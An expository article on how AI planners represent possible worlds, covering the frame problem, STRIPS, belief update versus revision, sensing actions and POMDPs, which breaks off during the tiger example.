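# How a planner reasons about the possible worlds its actions could bring about

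## Actions, states and possible worlds

Planning is choosing what to do by working out beforehand where different courses of action would lead. A planner is anyone or anything that does this, such as a commuter picking a route, a chess program, or a robot delivering a parcel. It needs some representation of the current situation, a set of possible actions, and a way to rank the results. Most of the situations it compares never happen, because it carries out at most one of the courses of action it considers, and even that one may not go as expected.

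Philosophers and computer scientists often treat these unrealised situations as possible worlds. Their use of the phrase comes from modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". Around 1960 several logicians, chiefly Saul Kripke, interpreted those words in terms of worlds. A statement can be true in some worlds and false in others, and it is necessary in a given world if it is true in every world that counts as an alternative to that one. Jaakko Hintikka applied the idea to knowledge in 1962. On his account, a person knows something if it is true in every world compatible with her knowledge. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) brought the idea into computing in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that a strategy would reach its goal, so they needed a notation for situations that had not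 yet happened.

### States, actions and histories

McCarthy and Hayes start from the situation, which they define as "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time". No one can describe a situation completely, so their program would hold only some facts about each one. In their example, a Mr. Smith has been offered $250 for his car and is not going to accept. The situation in which he sells is incompletely defined, since his mood and how quickly he would get back to his office are left open, but he knows enough about it to decide against selling.

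In practice, planners use states, which are coarser than complete possible worlds. A *state* is how things stand at one moment, as far as the planner's model distinguishes. The textbook section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* uses a delivery robot whose model has five features: where the robot is (one of four places), whether it has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot has the mail. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. The designer left out the robot's battery charge, perhaps mistakenly, so two moments that differ only in charge are the same state for this planner.

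A *description* is the set of sentences or features a planner uses to represent a state, and different descriptions can fit the same state. A physicist can describe a gas by the position and velocity of every molecule or by its temperature and pressure, but someone with a thermometer can use only the second description.

An *action* takes the planner from one state to another. In the simplest case it is a function from states to states, and a partial one, because some actions are impossible in some states. A robot cannot pick up coffee when it is nowhere near the coffee shop, for example. An action's precondition is what must hold before it can happen, and its effect is what it changes. The *transition function* takes a state and an action and returns the next state. If the robot is in the laboratory with the mail and moves clockwise, then in the next state it is in the mail room with the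 mail, and Sam still wants his coffee. Where the result is uncertain, the transition function instead returns a probability for each possible next state. A *world model* is whatever the planner uses to make such predictions, whether a table, a set of rules or something learned. A table is just about manageable with 64 states and six actions. Larger problems call for rules that list only what an action changes, but it is then difficult to work out what stays the same, which is called the frame problem.

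The steps in order form a *history*, one sequence of states, actions and observations. A *world* is a complete way things could be, including everything that happens over time, and a history is the part of a world that the planner's model tracks. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a tree of actions that branches on what the planner observes. A *policy* gives an action for every history the planner might be in, or for every state of its information. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of observations. With two actions and one yes-or-no observation before acting, there are four policies, and with five such observations there are 2³², more than four billion.

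The planner's *goal* is a condition that a state or history either meets or fails. Its *utility function* assigns a number to each state, history or world, with higher numbers for better ones. This section leaves open which of the three it should rate.

### A door that may be locked

Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel to an office. The door ahead may be locked, and the robot has no key. It can push the door or take a longer route through an open yard, where the parcel will get wet if it rains. The door is locked with probability 0.3, and it will rain with probability 0.2. The numbers at the right are utilities.

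```
Door unlocked (0.7)
├── push ───────┬── dry  (0.8)    100
│               └── rain (0.2)    100
└── go round ───┬── dry  (0.8)     80
                └── rain (0.2)     40

Door locked (0.3)
├── push ───────┬── dry  (0.8)     20
│               └── rain (0.2)     20
└── go round ───┬── dry  (0.8)     80
                └── rain (0.2)     40
```

Each path from left to right is one world, and there are eight. But the forks along a path are of three different kinds.

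The fork at the far left stands for ignorance, because the door is already locked or unlocked and the robot doesn't know which. The fork between pushing and going round stands for choice, which the robot makes itself. The last fork stands for chance, because the robot's actions don't affect whether it rains. People use "it is possible that" for all three, but a planner that doesn't distinguish them will make mistakes. If it treated the lock as a choice, it would pick the best world shown, where the door is open, and push, however likely the door was to be locked. If it treated its own action as something it didn't yet know, it would wait to find out what it was going to do instead of deciding.

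Many early planning programs avoided the difficulty by leaving out two of the three. According to Pollock's *Planning Agents*, planning theorists traditionally made the simplifying assumptions that the planner has all the relevant knowledge when it begins and that nothing important happens except as a result of its own actions. These assumptions leave only the planner's choice of actions to consider.

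Pollock also remarks that the second assumption follows from the first, since the planner would lack knowledge about an outside event. This makes the distinction between chance and ignorance somewhat less clear. McCarthy and Hayes assume that a situation and the laws of motion determine all future situations. If they are right, the rain already follows from the present state of the clouds, and the robot merely does not know it. The robot still has reason to distinguish chance from ignorance, because it can resolve its uncertainty about the lock by looking, but it cannot do anything to find out whether it will rain.

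Determinism also seems to threaten choice. If the laws fix everything, they fix what the robot will do, and it is unclear in what sense it could do anything else. McCarthy and Hayes answer by picturing the world as a system of connected automata (simple machines that pass signals to one another), with the planner as one of them. They determine what the planner can do by cutting the lines that carry its output and feeding in signals from outside. The planner can bring about anything that some sequence of these signals would eventually bring about, regardless of what it would in fact have sent. They think this is the right notion of "can", to a first approximation, for a machine that decides by reasoning, because such a machine has not yet computed what it will do. The answer depends on where one makes the cut. They note that if one cuts at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, since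 some sequence of joint movements would do it. If one cuts further in, at the nerves that drive the muscles, he cannot.

### Trees and lines

The drawing above has a tree for each state the door may be in, but possible worlds can be represented in other ways. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who formalised intention in 1990, took each possible world to be a time-line, a single sequence of events without end in either direction. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991; BDI stands for belief, desire and intention) replaced the line with a "time tree", which has one past and a branching future. Having several trees represents the agent's lack of knowledge, while the branches inside each tree represent the agent's options.

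The robot example, without the rain, shows the advantage of trees over lines. Before the robot decides, four lines are possible for all it knows: unlocked and push, unlocked and go round, locked and push, and locked and go round. It gets in through the door on only one of them. On another the lock stops it, and on the remaining two it never tries. A bare set of lines does not mark that difference, so it does not show whether the robot can get in through the door. Grouping the same lines into two trees, one for each state of the lock, does. The unlocked tree has a branch that leads through the door and the locked tree has none, so the robot cannot rule out that it has this option, but it does not believe that it has it. Both trees contain a branch for going round, so the robot does believe that it has that option.

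Rao and Georgeff have operators for this. Something is *optional* if it holds on at least one path from the present moment and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them. The agent believes whatever is true in every tree its beliefs allow. There are therefore different formulas for "the robot believes that getting in is optional" and "for all the robot knows, getting in is optional". Here the first is false and the second is true.

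Their "worlds" are whole trees, whereas a world as defined earlier is a single complete course of events, one path through a tree. For McCarthy and Hayes, possible worlds are situations, which last only an instant.

Trees are probably not necessary. McCarthy and Hayes use a single set of situations and define two relations on it. One, "shrug", links situations that a person cannot tell apart, and the other, "cohistorical", links situations of which one lies in the other's future. This also separates ignorance from the course of time, although they admit they could not think of any plausible axioms connecting the two relations. One could equally keep the lines and label each difference between them as the agent's doing or not. A planner needs some record of what settles each fork, which a tree's shape provides in part and a bare set of lines does not provide at all.

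Chance is harder to fit in. The chapter *Technical Framework* sets out another branching model, which includes chance in the tree. In that model, an agent that chooses action *a* limits the future to two branches, and a second agent's action determines which one occurs. The chapter calls actions "package deals" because an agent chooses a set of possible futures but cannot choose which of them occurs. The drawing of the robot's door follows this pattern.

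Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, take the opposite approach. They start from an ordinary decision tree, with nodes for choices, nodes for chance and end points with payoffs, and remove the chance nodes one at a time. For each result that chance could produce, they make a copy of the tree in which that result happens and weight the copy by the result's probability. They repeat this until the only nodes left in each tree are choices. Applied to the robot, this gives four trees: unlocked and dry (0.56), unlocked and rainy (0.14), locked and dry (0.24), locked and rainy (0.06). The weather is now represented in the same way as the lock, as something already settled but unknown. This doesn't affect the calculation of averages, but it loses the information that the robot could inspect the lock but not the weather. A planner that has to decide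 whether to stop and look must store that information separately.

### Weighing the worlds

The usual way to turn such a structure into a decision is to take an average. The expected utility of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(w | π) · u(w)

where the sum runs over every world w in which the planner does what π prescribes, P(w | π) is the probability of that world given the policy, and u(w) is its utility. The probabilities add up to 1 for each choice separately, as the textbook section *One-Off Decisions* sets it out, because the choice itself has no probability. (Add up all eight worlds in the robot's tree and the total is 2.)

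Pushing the door has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, and going round has an expected value of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72. The robot should therefore push, unless the probability that the door is locked rises above 0.35, in which case it should go round. If checking the lock first doesn't lower any of these values, a better policy is to check, then push if the door is unlocked and go round otherwise. This policy has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 72 = 91.6.

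The probability of a chance event can also depend on the planner's choice. In the lecture slides *Decisions under Uncertainty*, a robot chooses a long or short way past some stairs, with or without protective pads. The probability of an accident is 0.01 on the long way and 0.2 on the short way.

| Route and pads | Utility if accident | Utility if none | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, pads | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |
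| Long, no pads | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |
| Short, pads | 35 | 95 | 83.0 |
| Short, no pads | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |

The best choice is to take the short way with pads, even though an accident is unlikely there and the pads only slow the robot down if none happens. A planner that considered only the most probable future would leave the pads off.

The expected utility formula also works for a goal that is either met or not. *Decisions under Uncertainty* assigns utility 1 to the worlds that meet the goal and 0 to the rest, so expected utility equals the probability of success.

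A planner can use rules other than averaging, and the rule can change which option it picks. Under maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad, the parcel robot goes round through the yard, because the worst result there is worth 40 and the worst at the door is worth 20. Rao and Georgeff show the same reversal with Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who is considering a run for the Senate. Keeping his House seat is certain and worth 200 to him, winning a Senate seat is worth 300, and losing the Senate race is worth 100. Under maximin, he stands for the House with or without an opinion poll. If he maximises expected value instead, he commissions a poll and runs for the Senate if the answer is yes.

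Every calculation of this sort depends on the answers to two questions. The first is which worlds an action would bring about. The formula takes P(w | π) as given and does not specify where that number comes from or what it means to suppose an action that the planner may never perform. The second is by what standard the planner should compare those worlds. The example assumed without justification both the value of 100 for a dry parcel delivered on time and the decision to average.

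## What an action changes and what stays the same

A planner needs to predict the whole state that follows an action, but whoever writes its rules usually starts from a single main effect. For example, the main effect of driving through a doorway is that the robot is in the next room. The planner also needs to predict that the parcel on the robot's back moves with it, that the chairs in both rooms stay where they were, and that the robot can't get through if a cupboard is blocking the door.

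Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, distinguish three problems. The *frame problem*, already mentioned, is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, such as the chairs. The *ramification problem* is how to state everything it changes besides its main effect, such as the position of the parcel. The *qualification problem* is how to state everything that could prevent the action, such as the cupboard. Their standard example of a qualification comes from John McCarthy. Turning the key starts a car only if there is petrol in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact and there is no potato in the tailpipe, and one could keep adding conditions for ever.

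### What persists

The frame problem arises because a logical proof can use only what is in its premises. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, describe how it affected an earlier program by Cordell Green, which planned by proving theorems. Green's program had a rule that a robot at one place will be at another after it goes there, but this rule implies nothing about a box elsewhere in the room. The program also needed a rule that objects stay put when the robot moves, and after every move in a plan it might have to prove again that the box was still in its place. A planner can need a rule of this kind, called a frame axiom, for almost every pair of an action and a feature. The coffee robot, with six actions and five features, could need up to 30, and a planner with 100 actions and 1,000 features could need up to 100,000.

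STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, avoids frame axioms because it doesn't use logic to get from one state to the next. Each action has a precondition, a *delete list* of sentences that stop being true (or that may do so), and an *add list* of sentences that become true. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the example of a robot that pushes something, say a box, through a doorway into the next room. In words, the entry for this action is:

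| Part of the entry | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot and the box are both in the first room, and the door joins it to the second |
| Delete list | The robot is in the first room; the box is in the first room |
| Add list | The robot is in the second room; the box is in the second room |

If an action's precondition holds, the program copies its description of the current state, removes the sentences on the delete list and adds those on the add list. It assumes that every other sentence is still true. It uses theorem proving only within a single state, to check whether an action is possible there or whether the goal holds.

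This works well when the sentences are independent of one another, but often they aren't. Suppose the program has worked out from the positions of box 1 and box 2 that they are next to each other, and has stored that as another sentence. When the robot pushes box 1 away, the delete list removes the box's old position but not the stored sentence. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with this by dividing relations into primitive ones, such as position, and derived ones, such as being next to something. The program stores each derived sentence with the primitive sentences it depends on, and stops using it once any of those is deleted.

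Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to get a similar economy without leaving logic. For each feature that can change, he wrote one *successor-state axiom*, which covers every way the feature can become true and every way it can stop being true. Here is one for a robot that can drop things and mend them, where do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s:

Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ [a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x)] ∨ [Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x)]

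This axiom means that if action a is possible, object x is broken afterward exactly when either a was dropping x and x is fragile, or x was already broken and a was not repairing x. The second condition keeps broken things broken until they are repaired. The words "exactly when" rule out any other way of getting broken, so a whole vase is still whole after the robot goes to the kitchen. The planner with 1,000 features now needs 1,000 of these axioms instead of up to 100,000.

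Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that this solves only the representational part of the problem. The rules are short enough to write down, but a planner reasoning with them still has to carry each fact it needs through every step of a plan, including the steps that don't affect that fact.

The axioms also depend on someone having listed all the causes. Brachman and Levesque note that this kind of logic is limited in that it allows no hidden outside actions and no two actions at once. If a cat can knock the vase off its shelf, the axiom above is false. Indirect effects can also make an axiom false. A robot that goes to the desk also ends up next to any chair beside the desk, so it would be wrong to write that the robot is next to a chair exactly when it has gone to that chair and not left since.

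### The nearest world

Ginsberg and Smith consider a robot that moves a bookcase. Everything on the shelves moves with it, and in its new position the bookcase may cover a picture or a heating duct. They argue that the number of possible side effects grows exponentially with the complexity of the surroundings, so nobody can list them for every action. They propose writing the general constraints once (an object is in only one place at a time, an object on a duct blocks it) and deriving the side effects from them. In *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), the planner keeps one description of the current world. To predict an action's result, it constructs the nearest world to the current one in which the action's stated consequences hold.

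The idea of a nearest world comes from the philosophy of conditionals. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 proposed that "if I had dropped the vase, it would have broken" is true if the vase breaks in the world most like the actual one in which I drop it. A world in which I drop it onto a foam floor doesn't count, because it differs from ours more than it needs to. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single nearest world, while Lewis allowed ties. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) uses the version with ties. A function f takes a state s and a condition φ and selects the states closest to s in which φ holds. "If φ then ψ" is true at s when ψ holds in all the selected states. The function must select at least one state, and if φ already holds in s, then s must be among those selected.

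The account leaves open what makes one world nearer than another, so a planner needs some way of measuring it. (Decision theorists disagree about which conditionals a planner should use for its own choices, which is a later topic.) Ginsberg and Smith measure nearness by sentences. Let S be the set of sentences that describe the current world, P the protected sentences, which no action can make false, and C the consequences of the action. A possible world for C is then any set T of sentences from S and C such that

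1. T contains all of C,
2. T contains all the protected sentences in S,
3. T is consistent, and
4. no further sentence from S could be added without breaking condition 3.

The program finds such sets by looking for proofs that the consequences are false in the current world and removing a premise from each proof. If it finds several sets, it keeps only the sentences common to all of them. Here, a "possible world" means a description, usually an incomplete one.

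The same constraints can help with qualifications, but they aren't enough on their own. Suppose a robot arm has to move block A to where block B is standing. Two blocks cannot be in the same place, so the move may be impossible, or the arm may be strong enough to knock B aside, in which case the constraint leads to a side effect. If a rod joins the two blocks like a dumbbell, B moves along with A and isn't in the way, unless a third block stands where B has to go. In *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem* (1987), Ginsberg and Smith pair each action with the constraints that can block it. The program computes the action's result without those constraints, then checks whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the action is blocked. By their account, confirming that nothing blocks an action takes almost no extra computation.

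Someone still has to decide which constraints apply to which action. A potato will keep a car from starting, but presumably it would not stop the space shuttle from taking off. The method also doesn't predict what happens if the robot attempts a blocked action. Ginsberg and Smith say this requires a more detailed description, for instance in terms of forces and accelerations.

### Three requests about a television

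Winslett showed in *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988) that the method could give false answers. Her example is Aunt Agatha's living room, which has two ventilation ducts in the floor and contains a television, a bird cage and a newspaper. Every object is either on the floor or on a duct. A duct holds only one object, which blocks it, and the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked. All of these rules are protected. Agatha sends her robot, Tyro, to move things.

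At the start everything is on the floor. Agatha remembers that the television overheats without extra ventilation and asks Tyro to put it on one of the ducts. Then she remembers that she can't see it from the couch if it is on duct 2, so she asks him to put it on duct 1. Finally she remembers that the heat from duct 1 melts the television's plastic feet and asks him to take it off that duct. The planner's sentences about the television change with these requests.

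| Request | Sentences about the television afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | It is on the floor |
| Put it on one of the ducts | It is on duct 1 or duct 2 |
| Put it on duct 1 | It is on duct 1 or duct 2; it is on duct 1 |
| Take it off duct 1 | It is on duct 1 or duct 2; it is not on duct 1 |

The last row implies that the television is on duct 2. But Agatha asked only for it to come off duct 1, and Tyro may well have put it on the floor. The mistake comes from the "or" sentence, which the planner kept because the second request made it redundant without contradicting it.

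Suppose Agatha had asked for duct 1 straight away. The room would have been in the same state before the last request, with the television on duct 1 and everything else on the floor, but the description would not have included the "or" sentence. The planner would have correctly concluded that the television might be on duct 2 or on the floor. So its prediction depends on how it describes the state. Winslett argues that Ginsberg and Smith confused the state of the world with its description. The principle behind the frame problem is that an action changes as little as possible in the world, but their method minimizes changes to the description, which may not minimize changes to the world.

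Adding every sentence that follows from the description would stop the result from depending on which of them someone wrote down, but Winslett proved that the planner would then lose almost all its information whenever an action contradicted the description. It would keep only the new effect, the protected rules and what follows from them. Suppose, for example, that the television is on the floor and Tyro is about to put it on duct 1. The enlarged description contains "the television is not on duct 1, or the bird cage is on the floor", since both halves are true. It also contains "the television is not on duct 1, or the bird cage is not on the floor", since the first half is true. Once the television is on duct 1, these two sentences cannot both be true. Some of the largest consistent sets contain one and some contain the other. The planner keeps only what all these sets share, so it loses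 the bird cage's location.

### Least change in the world

Winslett's own method, the possible models approach, compares states. A *model* here assigns true or false to every basic sentence, such as "the newspaper is on duct 1", in a way that obeys the protected rules. If the planner's description leaves something open, it has several models. For an action with effects S, and for each model M of the current description, her method returns every model M′ such that

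1. S and the protected rules are true in M′, and
2. no other model satisfying condition 1 differs from M on fewer basic sentences.

"Fewer" means that one set of differences is contained in the other, not that it has a smaller number of members. The planner does this for each state the world may be in and collects all the results. Apart from the choice of protected rules, how the planner describes those states does not affect the results.

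Even so, the method doesn't at first give a useful answer to Agatha's three requests, because it allows the objects in her room to end up nearly anywhere. The same problem appears in a simpler case, where the television is on duct 1, the bird cage is on duct 2, and the newspaper and a magazine are on the floor. Tyro moves the television to the floor. If everything else stays where it was, duct 1 is now open and the room is no longer stuffy. If the newspaper lands on duct 1 at the same moment, the newspaper has moved, but the duct is still blocked and the room is still stuffy. Neither set of changes contains the other, so both count as minimal. Six outcomes are minimal in this sense, and in three of them the bird cage moves from duct 2 to duct 1.

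Winslett doesn't treat this as a mistake in her method. The description leaves out how the ducts work, and with strong enough suction a newspaper might fly onto one. If Agatha knows that her ducts don't do this, the planner needs that information too. A priority can supply it by having the planner minimise changes of location first, and only then changes in whether ducts are blocked or the room is stuffy. This priority leaves just one of the six outcomes, in which only the television has moved. After the three requests, it leaves two outcomes, with the television on duct 2 or on the floor and everything else on the floor, which is the right answer.

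The older method kept the bird cage in place without any priority, but only because the description gave its position explicitly. The newspaper's position followed from the other sentences, so the method allowed the newspaper, but not the magazine, to fly onto the duct, although both were on the floor.

Winslett acknowledges that she had algorithms only for special cases, and no independent theory of what actions mean with which to prove the method correct. She also acknowledges that the choice of basic sentences can affect the result, though she thought this unlikely to matter much in practice. Suppose two lamps are on and someone turns off the left one. If the basic sentences are "the left lamp is on" and "the right lamp is on", the right lamp is still on in the nearest state. If they are "the left lamp is on" and "the lamps match", both lamps are off in the nearest state. Either pair of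 sentences can describe all four states of the lamps.

### "Either, or both"

Some actions have effects that can turn out in more than one way. Suppose a book and a magazine are on the floor, and Tyro throws them towards the table so that at least one lands on it. Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Madalinska-Bugaj show in *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update* that Winslett's method gets this sort of case wrong. The three candidate outcomes are that only the book lands on the table, only the magazine does, or both do. The outcome with both contains every change found in the outcome with only the book, and one more, so condition 2 excludes it. The planner therefore concludes that exactly one of them is on the table. If the book had already been on the table, the planner would expect the action to change nothing, even though its effects are unpredictable.

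Whether it is a mistake to read "or" as "exactly one" depends on what the "or" describes. If Agatha tells Tyro to make sure that she has something to read on the table, and he never does more than he has to, he will bring one thing, or nothing if the book is already there, so least change is a reasonable prediction of what he will do. If the things are thrown instead, both may land on the table, and a planner that has ruled this out will be unprepared. Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, side with the critics. They argue that updating with an "or" should not turn it into "exactly one", and conclude from this and other tests that only two of the update methods they compared are satisfactory.

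Doherty and his co-authors repair the method by letting the basic sentences mentioned in the effect vary freely and holding all the others fixed. The planner first forgets whatever it believed about the book and the magazine, then adds that at least one of them is on the table, which leaves all three outcomes possible. Doherty and his co-authors also remove from the effect any basic sentence that makes no difference to whether the effect is true. For example, "the book is on the table" is logically equivalent to "the book is on the table and the magazine is, or the book is and the magazine isn't", and the longer version should not make the planner forget where the magazine was. Winslett had considered a similar policy and rejected it because it no longer represents minimal change.

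Holding everything else fixed brings back the problem of side effects. In an example that Doherty and colleagues take from earlier work, a light is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. Both switches are up, so the light is on. Then someone moves switch 1 down. We would expect the light to go off, but the constraint would also be satisfied if the light stayed on and switch 2 moved down by itself. Winslett's method without priorities returns both outcomes, and so does the repaired method if we simply add the constraint to the action's effect.

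The constraint is symmetrical, but causation runs only from the switches to the light. Doherty and colleagues therefore add causal rules, such as "if the switches differ, this causes the light to be off". When a rule's condition becomes true during an action, the sentences in its effect are allowed to change. Moving switch 1 makes the switches differ, so the light may go off. No rule allows switch 2 to move, so it stays up. Winslett's priority for locations has much the same function, since the objects' positions cause the ducts to be blocked and the room to be stuffy. In both cases, the planner finds the right nearest world only because someone has given it causal information, directly or indirectly.

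### Updating and revising

So far, the new sentence has described an action's effect. A planner can also learn that it was already wrong about the world. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argue that these cases need different rules. *Update* changes a description to reflect a change in the world, while *revision* takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a well-known set of principles for rational changes of belief. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that these principles suit revision but need drastic modification for update.

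Bonanno illustrates the difference with two separate rooms, A and B. Each has a light that comes on when something moves in the room and stays on until someone switches it off by hand. An agent outside knows that the lights are either both on or both off, and then learns in one of two ways that the light in B is on. In the first case, nobody has entered either room, and a camera shows that the light in B is on. The agent should conclude that the light in A is on too. In the second, the agent sees a robot enter room B. The light in B must now be on, but the agent has learned nothing about the light in A, which stays as it was.

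Update takes each state the world might be in, separately moves it to the nearest state in which the new sentence is true, and collects the results, as Winslett's method does. Revision instead treats the possible states as a group. If the new sentence is true in some of them, revision keeps those and drops the rest. If it is true in none of them, revision considers states outside the group.

*Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates an action's *ontic* effects, those on the world, from its *epistemic* effects, those on the agent's beliefs. Deleting a file is purely ontic if the computer gives no feedback, and the agent can then predict exactly what it will believe afterwards. Measuring a temperature is purely epistemic. Flipping a light switch and watching the lamp is both, and if the lamp stays dark, the agent learns that the bulb is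 broken or the power is off. A planner can split such an action into an ontic part and an epistemic part.

Bonanno doubts that the difference is as deep as people usually assume. He expresses both operations in terms of nearest states. If both lights are off, the nearest state with B's light on has both lights on in the camera case and only B's light on in the robot case. He thinks both operations can be understood as what the agent believes when supposing that B's light is on, and he questions whether either is really a response to new information. The planner still needs the right kind of nearness for each case, and it can't determine which from the sentence "B's light is on" alone.

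Often the planner can't be sure what has changed. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update rests on several strong assumptions, which may limit its use in AI. Suppose the parcel robot believes that the office door is unlocked and infers that somebody is inside. It then pushes the door and finds it locked. If somebody has just locked the door, there may still be a person inside. If the door was locked all along, the robot has lost its reason for thinking so.

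## Planning without knowing which world is actual

A planner often has to act before it can find out which state it is in. It can plan by reasoning about its *belief state*, which is either the set of states it thinks it may be in or a probability distribution over them. A set is enough if the plan must be certain to work and the planner's sensors are never wrong.

### Plans that work from every state

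Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, describe a high-security door. Pushing the door opens it if it is unlocked and jams it permanently if it is locked. Flipping the lock switches it between locked and unlocked. An agent wants the door open. It knows that the door is shut and not jammed, but not whether it is locked.

Suppose the agent can't inspect the lock. It then needs a sequence of actions that opens the door from either state in its belief state, {locked, unlocked}, and no such sequence exists. Pushing changes the set to {jammed, open}, and nothing will open a jammed door. Flipping the lock gives {unlocked, locked}, which is the same set, so repeated flipping doesn't help.

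If the lock instead had a switch that always left the door unlocked, the agent could plan to use the switch and then push. Its belief state would go from {locked, unlocked} to {unlocked} to {open}. The agent would know that the door was open without observing anything, because the switch leaves the door unlocked whichever state it started in.

*Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) calls planners *conformant* if they look for plans that work in every foreseeable case, and *contingent* if their plans branch on what the agent senses along the way. A conformant planner searches through sets of possible states, whereas an ordinary planner searches through individual states. Each action takes one set to another, and a plan succeeds if every state in the final set meets the goal.

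### What sensing changes

Suppose the agent can check the lock. Checking changes the agent's belief state but not the door. The agent can then follow the plan "check the lock; if it is locked, flip it and push; otherwise push". Without the check, it wouldn't know which branch to follow.

| After this step | Door locked at the start | Door unlocked at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Locked; belief state {locked, unlocked} | Unlocked; belief state {locked, unlocked} |
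| Check the lock | Locked; {locked} | Unlocked; {unlocked} |
| Flip the lock | Unlocked; {unlocked} | The plan skips this step |
| Push | Open; {open} | Open; {open} |

This treatment of sensing goes back to Robert Moore's doctoral dissertation. Like Hintikka, Moore represented knowledge by the set of worlds compatible with it, and he worked out how actions change that set. After an ordinary action, the compatible worlds are exactly those that result from doing the action in a world that was compatible before. An action that senses whether *f* is true also removes every world where *f*'s truth value differs from its actual one. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque later adapted Moore's account to the logic of situations that McCarthy and Hayes had begun, and proved that sensing actions change only what the agent knows.

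Son and Baral simplify this by pairing the actual state *s* with the belief state Σ. If Res(a, s) is the state that results from doing *a* in *s*, their two rules are:

- ordinary action *a*: (s, Σ) becomes (Res(a, s), {Res(a, s′) : s′ in Σ})
- sensing *f*: (s, Σ) becomes (s, {s′ in Σ : s′ agrees with s about f})

The first rule moves each possible state separately, as update does. The second keeps only the states that fit the new information, which is the easy case of revision. If the agent was wrong at the start, so that *s* was not in Σ, sensing may remove every state from the belief state, and the rules provide no way to recover.

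The second rule also depends on *s*, which the planner does not know. While planning, it can predict only that checking the lock will leave it with {locked} or with {unlocked}, and it must prepare for both. *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge during Planning and Execution* (Bacchus and Petrick, 1998) therefore separates an action's effects on knowledge at planning time from its effects at execution time. Its example is a software agent that lists the files in a directory. While planning, the agent knows that it will find out which files are there, but it learns their names only when it runs the command. The paper's planner has a separate database for facts whose truth value it will know by a given point in the plan.

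In many domains, a plan that covers every possible answer would be too large to construct. Bacchus and Petrick conclude that an agent must often start acting before it has finished planning. One of these early actions could make the goal impossible to reach, as pushing the locked door would.

### From sets to probabilities

Sets become much less useful when sensors make mistakes. If the check sometimes reports "locked" for an unlocked door, a "locked" result doesn't rule out either state, and the agent still has the set it started with. It needs to know how much more likely one state has become.

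*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses a model called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has states, actions and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each action in each state brings a reward, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total reward, usually with a discount on later rewards. Instead of seeing the state, the agent receives an observation *o*, with probability O(s′, a, o) if action *a* has led to state *s′*.

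Let b(s) be the probability the agent assigns to state *s*. After it does *a* and observes *o*, its new belief state is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over all states *s*. The sum predicts the effect of the action. Multiplying by O favours the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

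Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. An agent can recognise the goal, but the other squares look alike. When it tries to move east, it goes east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, staying put if a wall is in the way.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
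| After going east and not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After doing the same again | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent began in the fourth square with probability 1/3 and stayed there, against the wall, with probability 0.9, so the probability of both is 0.3. Dividing this by 2/3, the probability of not seeing the goal, gives a probability of 0.45 that the agent is in the fourth square after the first move. After the second move, the agent is probably in the easternmost square, on the far side of the goal.

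If the agent has computed these probabilities correctly, it doesn't need to remember its past actions and observations, because that history would add no information about its current state. A policy can therefore assign an action to each belief state instead of each history. The planner again has a problem in which it knows the state exactly, but the state is now a probability distribution.

The reward for an action in a belief state is the average of its rewards in the individual states, weighted by their probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that this looks strange, since the agent seems to earn a reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. But the agent doesn't choose its beliefs, because the belief-update formula determines them. If the model is correct, these beliefs are the true probabilities, so the average is the reward the agent should expect. With a wrong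 model, the agent could keep expecting rewards that it rarely gets.

### The tiger problem

In one example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which brings a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens either door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

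At the start the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, so opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the formula gives a probability of 0.85 that it is there. Opening the right-hand door is now worth

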